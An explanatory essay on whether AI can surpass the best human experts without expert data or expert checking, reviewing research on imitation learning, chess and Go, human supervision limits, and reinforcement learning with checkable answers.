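# Can AI exceed the best human experts in every field once expert training data and expert checking run out?

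## The question and the argument behind it

Large language models are computer programs that write text and code on request; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. They depend on human specialists at almost every stage. Specialists wrote much of the text from which the models learn, and AI companies pay specialists to write more examples and grade answers. When a model works on a research problem, a specialist has usually chosen the problem and reads the output. Some researchers expect the models to surpass the best human experts in every field despite this dependence. Others suspect that the models cannot become much better than the experts they depend on, because nobody could then teach them or tell their good answers from their bad ones.

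The bar in this dispute is the best-expert level, meaning the performance of the strongest living human specialist in a field, working with ordinary tools and time but without AI. Doubts that AI can pass this bar predate today's systems. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?*, a forum post from when people were extrapolating from OpenAI's GPT-3, disputed what it treated as a common opinion, that "GPT-8 cannot exceed human capacity". Its example of a feat beyond everyone in the training data was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, settled in November 2026.

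### How a model learns, and what a checker does

Training starts with imitation, which in its basic form always uses something a person wrote as the target. Developers give the model an enormous body of human writing and have it guess each small piece of text from the text before it. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model to make the piece the author actually wrote a little more probable. The model picks up grammar, chemistry and the habits of a good lawyer to the extent that they help with the guessing, without anyone programming them in. A second, much smaller round works the same way on examples that people, many of them specialists, write for the purpose, so that the model answers a question instead of adding more questions like it.

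In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers to a problem, each answer gets a score, and the algorithm shifts the model towards the kinds of answer that scored higher. This stage needs only a score, not a worked example to copy, so the source of the score matters a great deal. People can provide it by reading two answers and picking the better one. It can also come from a test that doesn't depend on human opinion, such as whether code runs or a proof is valid. AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, shows the scale this allows. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof-checking system, according to *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay by two leading AI researchers (Silver and Sutton, 2025).

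That proof-checking system is one kind of checker. A checker is anything that accepts or rejects an answer: a program, a proof assistant, an experiment, a person or another model. During training it scores the model's answers, and afterwards it helps users decide whether to rely on a result. Its most dangerous failure is the false accept, a wrong answer that it passes as right. In training, a false accept also teaches the model to produce more answers like it. A task is checkable if its answers can be judged right or wrong reliably, quickly and cheaply. Mathematics is checkable when people or models write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Even then, the proved statement may not capture what people wanted to know. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, thinks it is far more likely that someone has proved the wrong statement than that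 a mature proof assistant has accepted a bad proof. He mentions collision-avoidance software whose formal guarantee assumed that two objects were flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. A second AI model is a less reliable checker than a proof assistant. Researchers interviewed by MIT Sloan, the business school, call using one a "tempting shortcut", since two systems that share an assumption can confirm each other's mistakes.

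### The argument in premises

With those pieces in place, the sceptical argument runs like this:

1. Models learn from expert work.
2. Experts direct the models: they choose the problem and the approach, decide what to discard, and decide when to stop.
3. Experts catch the models' errors.
4. Experts certify the result. Their judgement settles whether an answer counts as right, in training and in use.
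5. Above the best-expert level, nobody can supply any of these four supports.
6. So AI stops at or near the best-expert level in at least some fields.

The first four premises describe current practice fairly well. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a shift from crowd workers to credentialed specialists as sources of training data, and mentions reports that OpenAI has paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) describes AI systems that work on great open problems much as a research team would, making many attempts in parallel, with some agents supervising others, while the human mathematician frames the question and guides the work. In *How useful is AI for research?*, Hsu (2026), a physicist who published a paper whose main idea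 came from an AI, compares the models to "a brilliant colleague who is also unreliable", who can make a trivial or profound mistake a second after a deep insight.

Silver and Sutton argue that certification, in which an expert decides in advance whether a proposed action is good, usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They also support premise 1, writing that imitation in isolation "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. For example, a model trained on the reasoning of a thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on the reasoning of three hundred years ago in Newtonian terms. On premise 5, Forethought writes that above human level "the reservoir is empty".

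Yet neither Forethought nor Silver and Sutton accept the conclusion. Silver and Sutton argue that people moved from one way of thinking to the next through contact with the world, by forming hypotheses, running experiments and seeing the results. They want AI to learn the same way, from its own experience, with rewards based on measured outcomes such as the strength of a new material or a student's exam results. In *Human, all too human*, a short forum post on what he calls the human data bottleneck, Turtel also asks for exploration and feedback from reality, and points out that AI surpassed people at Go and at predicting how proteins fold once it had both. Forethought expects progress to slow at the human-quality ceiling (the quality of the best training data that experts, or things they have built, can produce) and then to continue.

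The strongest published form of this argument is an argument against one way of building superhuman AI, though many people cite it as an argument against superhuman AI in general. To get from premise 5 to that broader conclusion, a sceptic must also assume, usually without saying so, that only human experts can provide the four supports. In any field where a program, an experiment or another model can replace the expert, the argument fails even if all five premises are true.

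Premise 5 is also less secure than it looks. People can sometimes recognise performance above the best-expert level even though, by definition, nobody working without AI performs above that level. For example, anyone with a calculator can multiply two long numbers and confirm a factorisation that no person could have found by hand. Forethought similarly argues that setting a hard problem and verifying the answer is easier than solving it. A reader who replied to Turtel questions the premise about data, arguing that no human mind has ever held the top skills of every field at once and that the existing records very probably contain patterns no one has noticed. If so, even a fixed stock of human data could let a model go somewhat beyond what people have concluded from it.

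### What counts as exceeding experts

"Better than experts" covers several claims of very different strength, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from swapping one for another.

The answer depends largely on which experts AI is compared with. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, specialists with PhDs answer about 65% correctly. The strongest GPT-4 baseline scored 39% in late 2023 and the leading model of 2026 scores about 94%, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026). The leading model therefore outperforms the typical specialist on this test. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a similar standard when he judges Anthropic's newest model to be "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. A model could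 meet that standard and still be worse than the best person in every field.

In persuasion, AI has been compared with people much nearer the top of their field. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with nearly 19,000 conversations, in which AI systems competed against laypeople, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI was reliably more persuasive, even after the experts had used a coaching tool that let them practise against it and see what it would have said at key moments. The coached experts matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, which suggests that its advantage came from producing more information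 faster. That advantage still counts, because the best-expert level includes the speed at which specialists ordinarily work. A model could be above that level and still lose to a team of top specialists with AI of its own.

Winning a contest is also different from doing the job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, said that medicine should stop training radiologists and predicted that the profession would be gone by 2021. Cantrill (2026), in *Fool's Expertise*, points out that the prediction overlooked how much radiologists do besides read images, so a program that reads images better does not by itself replace a radiologist. AI can outperform professionals at real work. In the last of the persuasion experiments, it was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried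 to automate Epoch*, found that AI still fell short at their own research organisation, Epoch AI. On tasks that its staff do regularly, the two leading models met 65% of the standards to which Epoch holds an employee. The researchers count that as failure because a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back.

An AI could also exceed the best experts without anyone knowing it. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, gives the example of chess. In 1970 grandmasters could rank programs sensibly by grading their moves. By the late 1990s this no longer worked, because the moves grandmasters favoured were not always the ones that won. Chess programs could still be ranked by playing one another, since every game has a result, but medicine has no equivalent contest. If a model detects a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one, a test that uses doctors'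 labels as its answer key will record a mistake. Somebody would have to follow up the patient a year later to find out that the model was right.

Manheim's point weakens only part of the sceptical argument. If experts cannot certify answers above their own level, people may be unable to confirm that a model has surpassed the experts, but that alone does not stop it from doing so. Where the same expert judgement also supplies the score in training, this limit does stop the model from surpassing them, or at least greatly slows its progress.

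### What "every field" commits one to

One lasting exception is enough to refute the claim that AI can exceed the best experts in every field. The sceptic's conclusion is only about "at least some fields", so no number of new theorems can overturn it. Chess engines disproved the stronger claim, that AI can exceed the best experts in no field, years ago. A field in which AI trails in December 2026 is a lasting exception only if something keeps AI behind there, such as the lack of both a usable checker and any substitute for one.

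Weaker claims are often mistaken for the claim that AI can exceed the best human experts in every field. Schneier on Security's *Where AI Provides Value* (2025) argued that no single human could outperform the top models across everything the models do, even if skilled people still beat them at each task. A model can meet that standard by being mediocre at many things, because it is compared with one person across the whole range. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives the usual definition of superintelligence as exceeding human intelligence "in practically all domains", which is weaker than "every field" because "practically" allows exceptions.

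### Where AI stands, and where each premise comes up

In mathematics, AI has surpassed experts by solving problems they had failed to solve for decades. Pagel counts about three famous open problems solved per year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and thirteen in 2026, all with AI (the thirteen include a candidate theory of quantum gravity). Results in other fields are uneven. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI repeated its test in November with six models, including the top two on its general capability index, and none met the employee standard. The Center for AI Safety reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional, up from a best of 2.5% when the benchmark came out. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The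 missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified answers and open-ended ones. This is roughly what one would expect if being able to check answers matters more to AI progress than having experts to learn from.

The first parts cover premise 1, on learning from expert work. Their topics are how an imitator can outperform the people it imitates, training with checkable answers, and making data that experts cannot supply. The part on long work tests premise 3 by tracing how small errors build up when no expert catches them. The part on expert direction covers premise 2. Three parts cover premise 4: one on certifying mathematics that no expert can follow, one on measuring AI in fields without a proof checker, and one on how people can judge work they could not do themselves. All of these parts bear on premise 5, and the conclusion returns to premise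 6 field by field.

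## How a model that imitates people can outperform them

A language model that imitates experts can outperform them because it learns from a very large number of people at once, unlike a student who copies a single teacher and can at best match that teacher. These people know different things, make different mistakes and write down facts about the world that they can't explain, which gives the model room to do better than they do. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses that term for a model outperforming every person it learned to imitate, and reports producing this result in chess.

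### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained separate small language models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 (a higher rating means a stronger player). They trained each model to predict what came next in the text of a game, without giving it a board, the rules or any reward for winning. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, set to three strengths.

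The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but only when the researchers lowered a setting called the temperature. A language model gives every possible next move a probability. At temperature 1, it picks moves in proportion to those probabilities, so it plays like a random player from its training data and makes the same kinds of blunders. Near temperature 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

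Suppose 40% of players find the good move in some position, and the other 60% split evenly between six blunders. A model that has learned these frequencies blunders 60% of the time at temperature 1. Near temperature 0, it almost always plays the good move, because each blunder is less common.

Zhang and colleagues proved that an imitator can't outperform the best expert without an adjustment such as lowering the temperature, at least in a simplified setting where every expert contributes equally to every situation. A model that reproduces the crowd's frequencies exactly earns the crowd's average score, which can't exceed the best expert's score. Lowering the temperature can help the model outperform the best expert, but only if the crowd's most popular choices are better overall than that expert's.

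Most of the gain came from a few positions. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 improved its chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions, according to Stockfish's estimates. This fits how weaker players lose, which is by playing reasonably until they make a serious mistake at a key moment. Since they make different mistakes, the most common move is often a sound one.

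The effect did not appear in the model trained on players rated up to 1500, which played no better than they did. The researchers suspect that these players' games were not varied enough. In positions common enough to compare, players' choices varied less as the rating cap rose. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player also lacks knowledge that a 2000 player has, and other 1500 players lack the same knowledge.

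These ratings are also modest. The weakest version of Stockfish in the test was rated about 1550, and the model trained on players rated up to 1000 would probably still lose to it more often than not. Zhang and colleagues write that they have shown only that a model can remove errors, and offer no evidence that it can find solutions a human expert could not.

### When a vote helps and when it hurts

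Playing the most popular move amounts to holding a vote. Take five players who choose independently between two moves, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right when at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

So the group is right 68% of the time, although no member does better than 60%. With 25 such players, the group's accuracy rises to about 85%.

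Now suppose the position contains a trap, and each player has only a 40% chance of being right. A majority vote of five players is then right 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 only 15%, so voting makes the mistake more common. A low-temperature model likewise plays the popular mistake nearly every time, even though two players in five would have avoided it. Training the model on more games from the same kind of player would only improve its prediction of which move is popular.

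The arithmetic also depends on the players judging independently. If all 25 players learned the opening from the same book, their votes together are worth little more than one. Experts in a field often share textbooks, teachers and assumptions, so a large group of them may hold far fewer independent opinions than it has members.

### Three ways to combine what people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform the people it imitates. One is voting, which the paper calls skill denoising. In skill selection, the model learns each subject mainly from the people who know it. In skill generalization, it combines pieces of knowledge that no single person had all of.

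To test all three, they built a web of facts about fictional people, places and things, so that no model could have already been trained on them. They then simulated experts who each knew part of the web and, in the tests of denoising and selection, held false beliefs about the rest. They trained a language model on the experts' paragraphs and tested it by having it complete facts.

In the denoising test, each expert knew only 20% of the facts. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at low temperature, but stayed close to the experts' own level at temperature 1. People who are usually wrong can be right as a group when a question has many possible answers, because their wrong answers scatter. If 20 experts give the correct answer and each wrong answer gets only two or three votes, the correct answer wins. This wouldn't work with only two possible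 answers, because everyone who was wrong would choose the same one.

Skill selection can work even where most people share the same misconception, but only if people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers, for example, comment on law more often than other people do. In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues gave each expert only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they kept closely enough to their own subjects. It fell as experts wrote more about things they didn't know. Skill selection therefore works badly on any subject where uninformed people do most of the writing.

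Selection also explains why a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky in one conversation, which few people could do. But someone in the training data already knew the answer to each question, so selection doesn't take a model past the best specialist in any single field.

Skill generalization is the only one of the three that can produce an answer none of the experts had. Suppose one expert knows which town a composer was born in, and another knows which river runs through that town. Neither can say which river runs through the composer's birthplace, but a model that has learned from both might. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts and on 80,000 examples that each joined two facts known to the same expert. When they asked it to join facts known to different experts, it got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies such as naming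 the most common answer of the right type.

More varied data had limited benefit. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of joined examples, but the experts could supply only 80,000. Rephrasing the single facts raised accuracy from 34% to 37%, and rephrasing the joined examples had no effect. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised accuracy much more, to over 60%. Once the model has named the town, each remaining step is a fact that some expert knew, so the problem becomes one of selection.

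Joining two known facts is a small part of research, and Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out what they call skill discovery. *GIANTS* (2026) comes closer to real science by testing whether a model can use earlier literature to anticipate the main insight of a later paper. Training the model to imitate real insights improved it only slightly, while reinforcement learning that rewarded closeness to the real insight improved it much more reliably. Both methods used the same human papers as targets, so the model could learn more from those papers than it did by imitation.

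### Predicting more than the writer understood

A different argument is that an AI could surpass people by learning to predict what they record. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI could be catastrophic, make it in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that has read only texts from before 1601 and has to predict entries in the journal of Tycho Brahe, an astronomer who measured the positions of the planets for years. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion, but Johannes Kepler later used his measurements to show that planets move in ellipses. The AI would score better the more accurately it predicted where Mars would appear next, so training would strengthen any part of it that could work out how Mars moves, even if Brahe could not.

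Yudkowsky had earlier used prime numbers to make the same point, that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, in a 2023 post called *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. The internet probably contains a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts it from left to right has to factorise each product.

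Dearnaley (2023) takes the opposite view in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively). He argues that a very large model of human writing would simulate people extremely accurately, but not anyone much cleverer than people, because nobody like that wrote any of the training text. A reader replied that a model might need to understand physics better than physicists do to predict an experimental physics paper very accurately, since the results don't depend on what the physicists expected.

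Both could be right. A model might learn the orbit of Mars to predict Brahe's journal, yet still answer a user's question about Mars as an educated person of 1601 would, because text from 1601 usually gives that kind of answer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related point in a reply to Yudkowsky's post. He expects such models to become much smarter than people in the limit, but notes that the training objective alone doesn't determine how a model does its most useful thinking.

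Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that learning to predict people can, in principle, make a model better than the people it imitates. They treat whether today's designs, training methods and data are good enough as a separate question. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested something very close to their example, with a discouraging result. They trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same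 search recovered Newton's law of gravity.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identified much of what had gone wrong with the earlier model. It had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, so it had to learn from scratch which positions lay near each other, and it never learned this well. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data so that the model learned to recover from its own small errors. When given a hundred past positions, their model represented orbits as Kepler had, with the dimensions of each planet's ellipse almost exactly right. It represented Newton's forces precisely only when the researchers limited it to the last two positions.

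This result supports the argument about Brahe, but it also shows how much can depend on people. Better prediction alone didn't lead the model to compute Newton's forces, since the version that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately than the one that computed forces. The researchers restricted the model to two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need no more. They also had to know what an ellipse or a force looks like to find it inside the network, which doesn't output a law. And they gave the model an easier problem than Brahe's data would have posed, with clean orbits around a fixed sun instead of sightings from a moving Earth.

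A fuller test would use a language model with a real historical cut-off. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents one with 13 billion parameters, trained only on text from before 1931. Researchers can check whether such a model produces ideas that people first had later.

### The theory that human supervision leaves an error floor

The most formal case against surpassing human teachers comes from Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*. It concerns a learner that is trying to get some true answer right but sees only what people say about that answer, in the form of labels, rankings or written text. The main theorem says that such a learner keeps making more errors than necessary, however large the model and however much data it has. It rests on three main assumptions:

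1. Everything the learner finds out about the true answer comes through people.
2. With enough data, training finds the best possible fit to what people say.
3. The best fit to what people say is not the best fit to the truth, and there is a definite gap between the two.

The proof is short. Training converges on the best fit to the human signal, that fit misses the truth by at least the gap, and there is no other information to correct it. The result depends mostly on the third assumption, which already supposes that the gap exists, so the theorem is only as useful as the reasons for expecting one.

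Rodriguez Dominguez offers reasons from six branches of theory. The easiest to picture comes from causal inference. If people give the same label to two different truths, no learner can use the labels to tell them apart. The earlier scan with a cancer that no doctor can see is an example. If radiologists mark both it and a healthy scan as clear, a model that learns only from their labels can't learn that the two scans differ. Information theory gives a more general version of this limit, which is that a model can't contain more information about the truth than the human signal carried.

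The theory attributes the gap to random labelling errors, people's biased preferences, and details that language doesn't convey. Random errors are the weakest of these explanations, because Zhang and colleagues proved that a low-temperature model can outperform even a single expert whose mistakes are purely random. Shared errors and missing details are harder to remove, as the voting example and the two scans show.

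A signal from outside can lower the floor if it carries information about the truth that people didn't supply, and it removes the floor if it settles the answer, as a biopsy would for the two scans. According to the theory, another model's opinions wouldn't be enough, because they can average out some noise but add no fundamentally new information about the truth.

The experiments illustrate the theory more than they test it. In one, a scoring system had to pick the correct solution from pairs of answers to school mathematics problems. With only a human-style score, it picked correctly 69.6% of the time. With the answer key as the score, it was necessarily right every time. On programming problems, a score based on human stylistic preferences was right 48.1% of the time, and a score based on running the code was right 100% of the time. An equal mix of the two did no better than the human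 score alone, which Rodriguez Dominguez attributes to the way the scores were rescaled. On real human preference data, the small models trained only on human judgements agreed with held-out judgements less than half the time, which is worse than chance. This suggests the models had not learned the task, so the result provides little evidence about whether a floor exists.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem doesn't put the floor at human level, because it compares the learner with the best possible performance, not with the people who taught it. The chess models trained on weak players beat those players while still falling far short of perfect play. The theory also doesn't rule out the case of Brahe's journal. The information about Mars went through a person, but Brahe recorded the positions accurately, so the numbers still contained what he failed to understand.

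### The average expert and the best one

A model that imitates people can outperform the average expert fairly easily, but outperforming the best one is much harder. In the voting example, five players who are each right 60% of the time produce a majority that is right 68% of the time, which is better than any of them but worse than a specialist who is right 75% of the time. Twenty-five such players would beat the specialist, but only on questions that ordinary players usually get right. The best people in a field stand out largely because they are right where most of their colleagues are wrong. On those questions the majority tends to choose a wrong answer, and adding voters makes this more likely.

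If the training data shows who knows what, selection can keep a specialist's knowledge from being outvoted, but it can't add to that knowledge. A model can still outperform the specialist by removing random slips. For example, a model that imitated one great surgeon's decisions without the lapses caused by tiredness would make better decisions than the surgeon. How much better depends on how many of the surgeon's errors are lapses and how many come from things no surgeon knows. The second kind probably makes up a larger share of errors at the top of a field, as the failure of the 1500 chess model suggests.

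Speed is a more certain advantage. Dearnaley, despite his scepticism, expects a large enough model to write in a single pass, without editing, the kind of text that takes a team of people days or weeks. That speed could let an imitator outperform the best experts on some tasks without any new knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares count applying human techniques faster and more consistently as one way for students to outdo their masters. They give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players after learning from human games. But AlphaGo also played a great many games against itself, so it doesn't show what imitation can do alone.

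A model that imitates people has the most room to outperform the best expert at making discoveries hidden in existing records. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) uses an old statistical method to explain why such discoveries come with errors. If a naturalist's notebook contains many species seen only once, there are probably many others the naturalist hasn't seen. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in a model's training data, a well-calibrated model should give substantial probability to statements it has never seen. Some of those statements are true, and these are the model's discoveries, but others are false.

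The ratio of false statements to discoveries depends on how much the data narrows the plausible candidates. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, the model will average one false statement per discovery. If each has a one-in-ten chance, it will average nine. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the link between one-off facts and discoveries by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA with given effects on gene activity. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cut-off. Models whose training data contained more one-off facts made more discoveries.

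A model that has learned only from records can therefore propose true claims that no expert has written down, contrary to the sceptical argument. But it also proposes false ones that it rates as equally plausible. Someone has to make and measure its new materials to find out which have the properties it predicts.

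## Training on answers that can be checked

When an automatic check can separate a model's good proposals from its bad ones, it can also score them for reinforcement learning, so experts don't have to.

### How a checker takes over from a teacher

In the usual method for language models, one round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight or sixteen, with some randomness so that they differ.
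2. The checker gives each answer a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer ends up with +0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25.
4. The algorithm makes answers with positive numbers more probable and answers with negative numbers less probable, then moves on to the next problem.

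The score depends only on the result, so training can strengthen a method that the model rarely uses and no expert would recommend.

Step 3 also explains why the model needs harder problems as it improves. Once it gets all eight answers right, the average is 1, every answer ends up with 0, and the model learns nothing more from that problem. This happens quickly. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the same mathematics problems twenty times. The share of problems on which it got at least seven of eight answers right rose from 16% to 64%.

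Problems that are too hard have the same effect. If all eight answers are wrong, the average is 0 and so is every adjusted score. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model is therefore most likely to learn nothing from problems just beyond its ability, where it most needs to learn something new. The method works best on problems that the model solves occasionally.

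### When checking is easier than solving

A model can learn from problems that its developers couldn't solve themselves, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, finding which of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 38, 47, 59 and 66 add up to 150 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 14, 23, 47 and 66 do. The difference in effort grows with the length of the list. Forty numbers allow about a trillion selections, yet checking one of them never takes more than 39 additions.

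A small change to the question can make the answer much harder to check. If someone claims that no selection from the forty numbers adds up to a certain total, they can't prove it with one short sum, and known methods for confirming the claim have to rule out a vast number of selections. The same difficulty arises whenever someone claims that an answer is the best possible one. Checking can also be slow or expensive, such as when the only way to test a treatment is to follow patients for years.

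Even a fast and perfect checker may not help much with finding the answer, because a "no" rules out only the answer that the model just tried. *Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) gives the exact number of checks needed when all candidates are equally likely and only one is right. If the answer consists of k yes-or-no choices, being certain of finding it can take 2^k − 1 checks, which is about a trillion for forty choices. Information from elsewhere can reduce this number. For example, solutions to easier related problems can rule out many candidates at once. Each well-chosen bit of information halves the number of checks. A language model already has a lot of this information from human text, which is why its guesses are good enough for a checker to be useful.

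### Go without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without the human games that AlphaGo had first learned from. It started with the rules, some facts about the symmetry of the board and a neural network that played at random. The program played against itself, using the network to look ahead before choosing each move. Training then adjusted the network to predict those moves and the winner of the game, which improved the next round of looking ahead.

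After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and after 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version. Self-play also provided suitable practice, because the opponent was always about as good as the program. Games stayed difficult but winnable, and the rules determined who had won.

AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5185, more than 1,500 points above the best human players, according to the blog post *truth from zero* (2017). By the standard rating formula, a player 1,500 points behind would win about one game in 5,600. DeepMind (2017) also reported that the program had found unconventional strategies of its own.

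AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It played 100 chess games against the program Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, so it didn't win by examining more positions. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one design could master Go, chess and shogi, since strong programs had previously relied on techniques specific to each game.

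These programs show that a system can surpass the best experts without their examples or their judgement of its answers. People still chose the games and designed the learning method. Varoquaux, a researcher who writes about AI for the French newspaper *Les Echos*, says the programs succeeded because they could run experiments very quickly and it was easy to tell whether they had won. He named mathematics as the next candidate, because a proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid, just as the rules of a game determine who has won.

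### What Go implies about other experts

The move that AlphaGo Zero's network rated most probable matched the human professional's move in only about half of positions. Gavin Leech argues in *A ceiling for human expertise* that, because AlphaGo Zero is far better than any human, top players must choose worse moves at least half the time. Go is also unusually easy for people to learn well, because it has few rules and gives quick, objective feedback. Leech concludes that experts in more complex fields should make suboptimal decisions at least as often.

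In the first part of the argument, every disagreement counts as a human error. But if a position has two equally good moves, two perfect players who choose between them at random will disagree half the time. The figure also measures only the network's first choice, before the program looks ahead, and it gives a trivial difference the same weight as a blunder. Leech himself doubts whether he should treat a game as a set of independent moves, since some moves are good only as part of a particular plan. A better measure of human error would be how much each move reduces the chance of winning.

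The inference from Go to other fields is even weaker. How often experts choose badly depends on how many options they have, how much those options differ, and how easy the field is to learn. A Go player often has more than two hundred legal moves, while a doctor treating a common infection may have two sensible drugs to choose from and may nearly always pick the right one.

Leech's broader suspicion may still be right. The rating gap is good evidence that centuries of serious play left people far below what is possible in Go, despite excellent conditions for learning. Experts are unlikely to have come closer to the limit in fields where they rarely find out whether they were right. But in those fields, a model would also struggle to find out whether its answers were right.

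### New ability or better use of old ability

AlphaGo Zero began with no skill, so everything it could do must have come from self-play. A language model has absorbed a great deal of human knowledge before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds new abilities or only makes the model use its existing ones more reliably. If it adds none, what experts have written might still limit the model.

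Most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. So pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 roughly measures which problems it can solve at all.

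Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, which gives a pass@256 of 99%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one run, pass@1 (the share of problems solved in a single attempt) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The base models could also solve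 nearly all the problems that their trained versions solved. Training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, however, did widen the range of problems it could solve.

One early reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), proposed counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, because a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. But lucky guesses probably don't explain much of the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems it rarely got right, and found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is very hard.

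Chen and colleagues accept the decline but blame it on training for too long on problems that the model can already solve. If the model answers a problem correctly even one time in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is nearly 100%. More training on the problem can't raise that figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 on two difficult tests from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but it made a larger number unsolvable.

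They then trained only on problems for which the model had not yet produced a right answer, using a version of the method that makes wrong answers less probable even when every answer in the group is wrong. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also reports that learning only from rejected answers gave a lead that grew with the number of attempts.

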